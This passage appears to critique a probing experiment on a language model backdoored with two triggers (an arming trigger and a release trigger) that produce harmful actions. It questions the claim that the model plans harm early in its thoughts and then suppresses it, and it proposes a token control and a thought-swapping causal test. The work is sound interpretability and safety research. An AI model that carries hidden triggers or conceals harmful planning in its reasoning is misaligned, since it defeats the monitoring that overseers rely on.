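Ramjee trained a probe at each thought to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with the release trigger alone. He then tested the probes on runs with the arming trigger alone and runs with neither, where the model's actions are nearly always moral. Accuracy was 89.4% at the first thought but only 58.3% at the sixth. He concludes that the model plans something harmful early and then suppresses it.

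The probe might instead be detecting the arming trigger. In both training and testing, only one group contains the trigger token, and attention can carry traces of it into the thoughts. The decline from the first thought to the sixth could just be those traces fading. A control could add a token that the model had learned to ignore and check whether a probe detects it equally well.

Even a probe that passed this control would show only that the thoughts contain the property. To test whether the thoughts cause the harmful action, an experimenter could run the model with both triggers and replace its thoughts with those from a run with the release trigger alone. If the action stayed immoral, the original thoughts would still have been a useful warning sign, but the model did not need them to produce the action.
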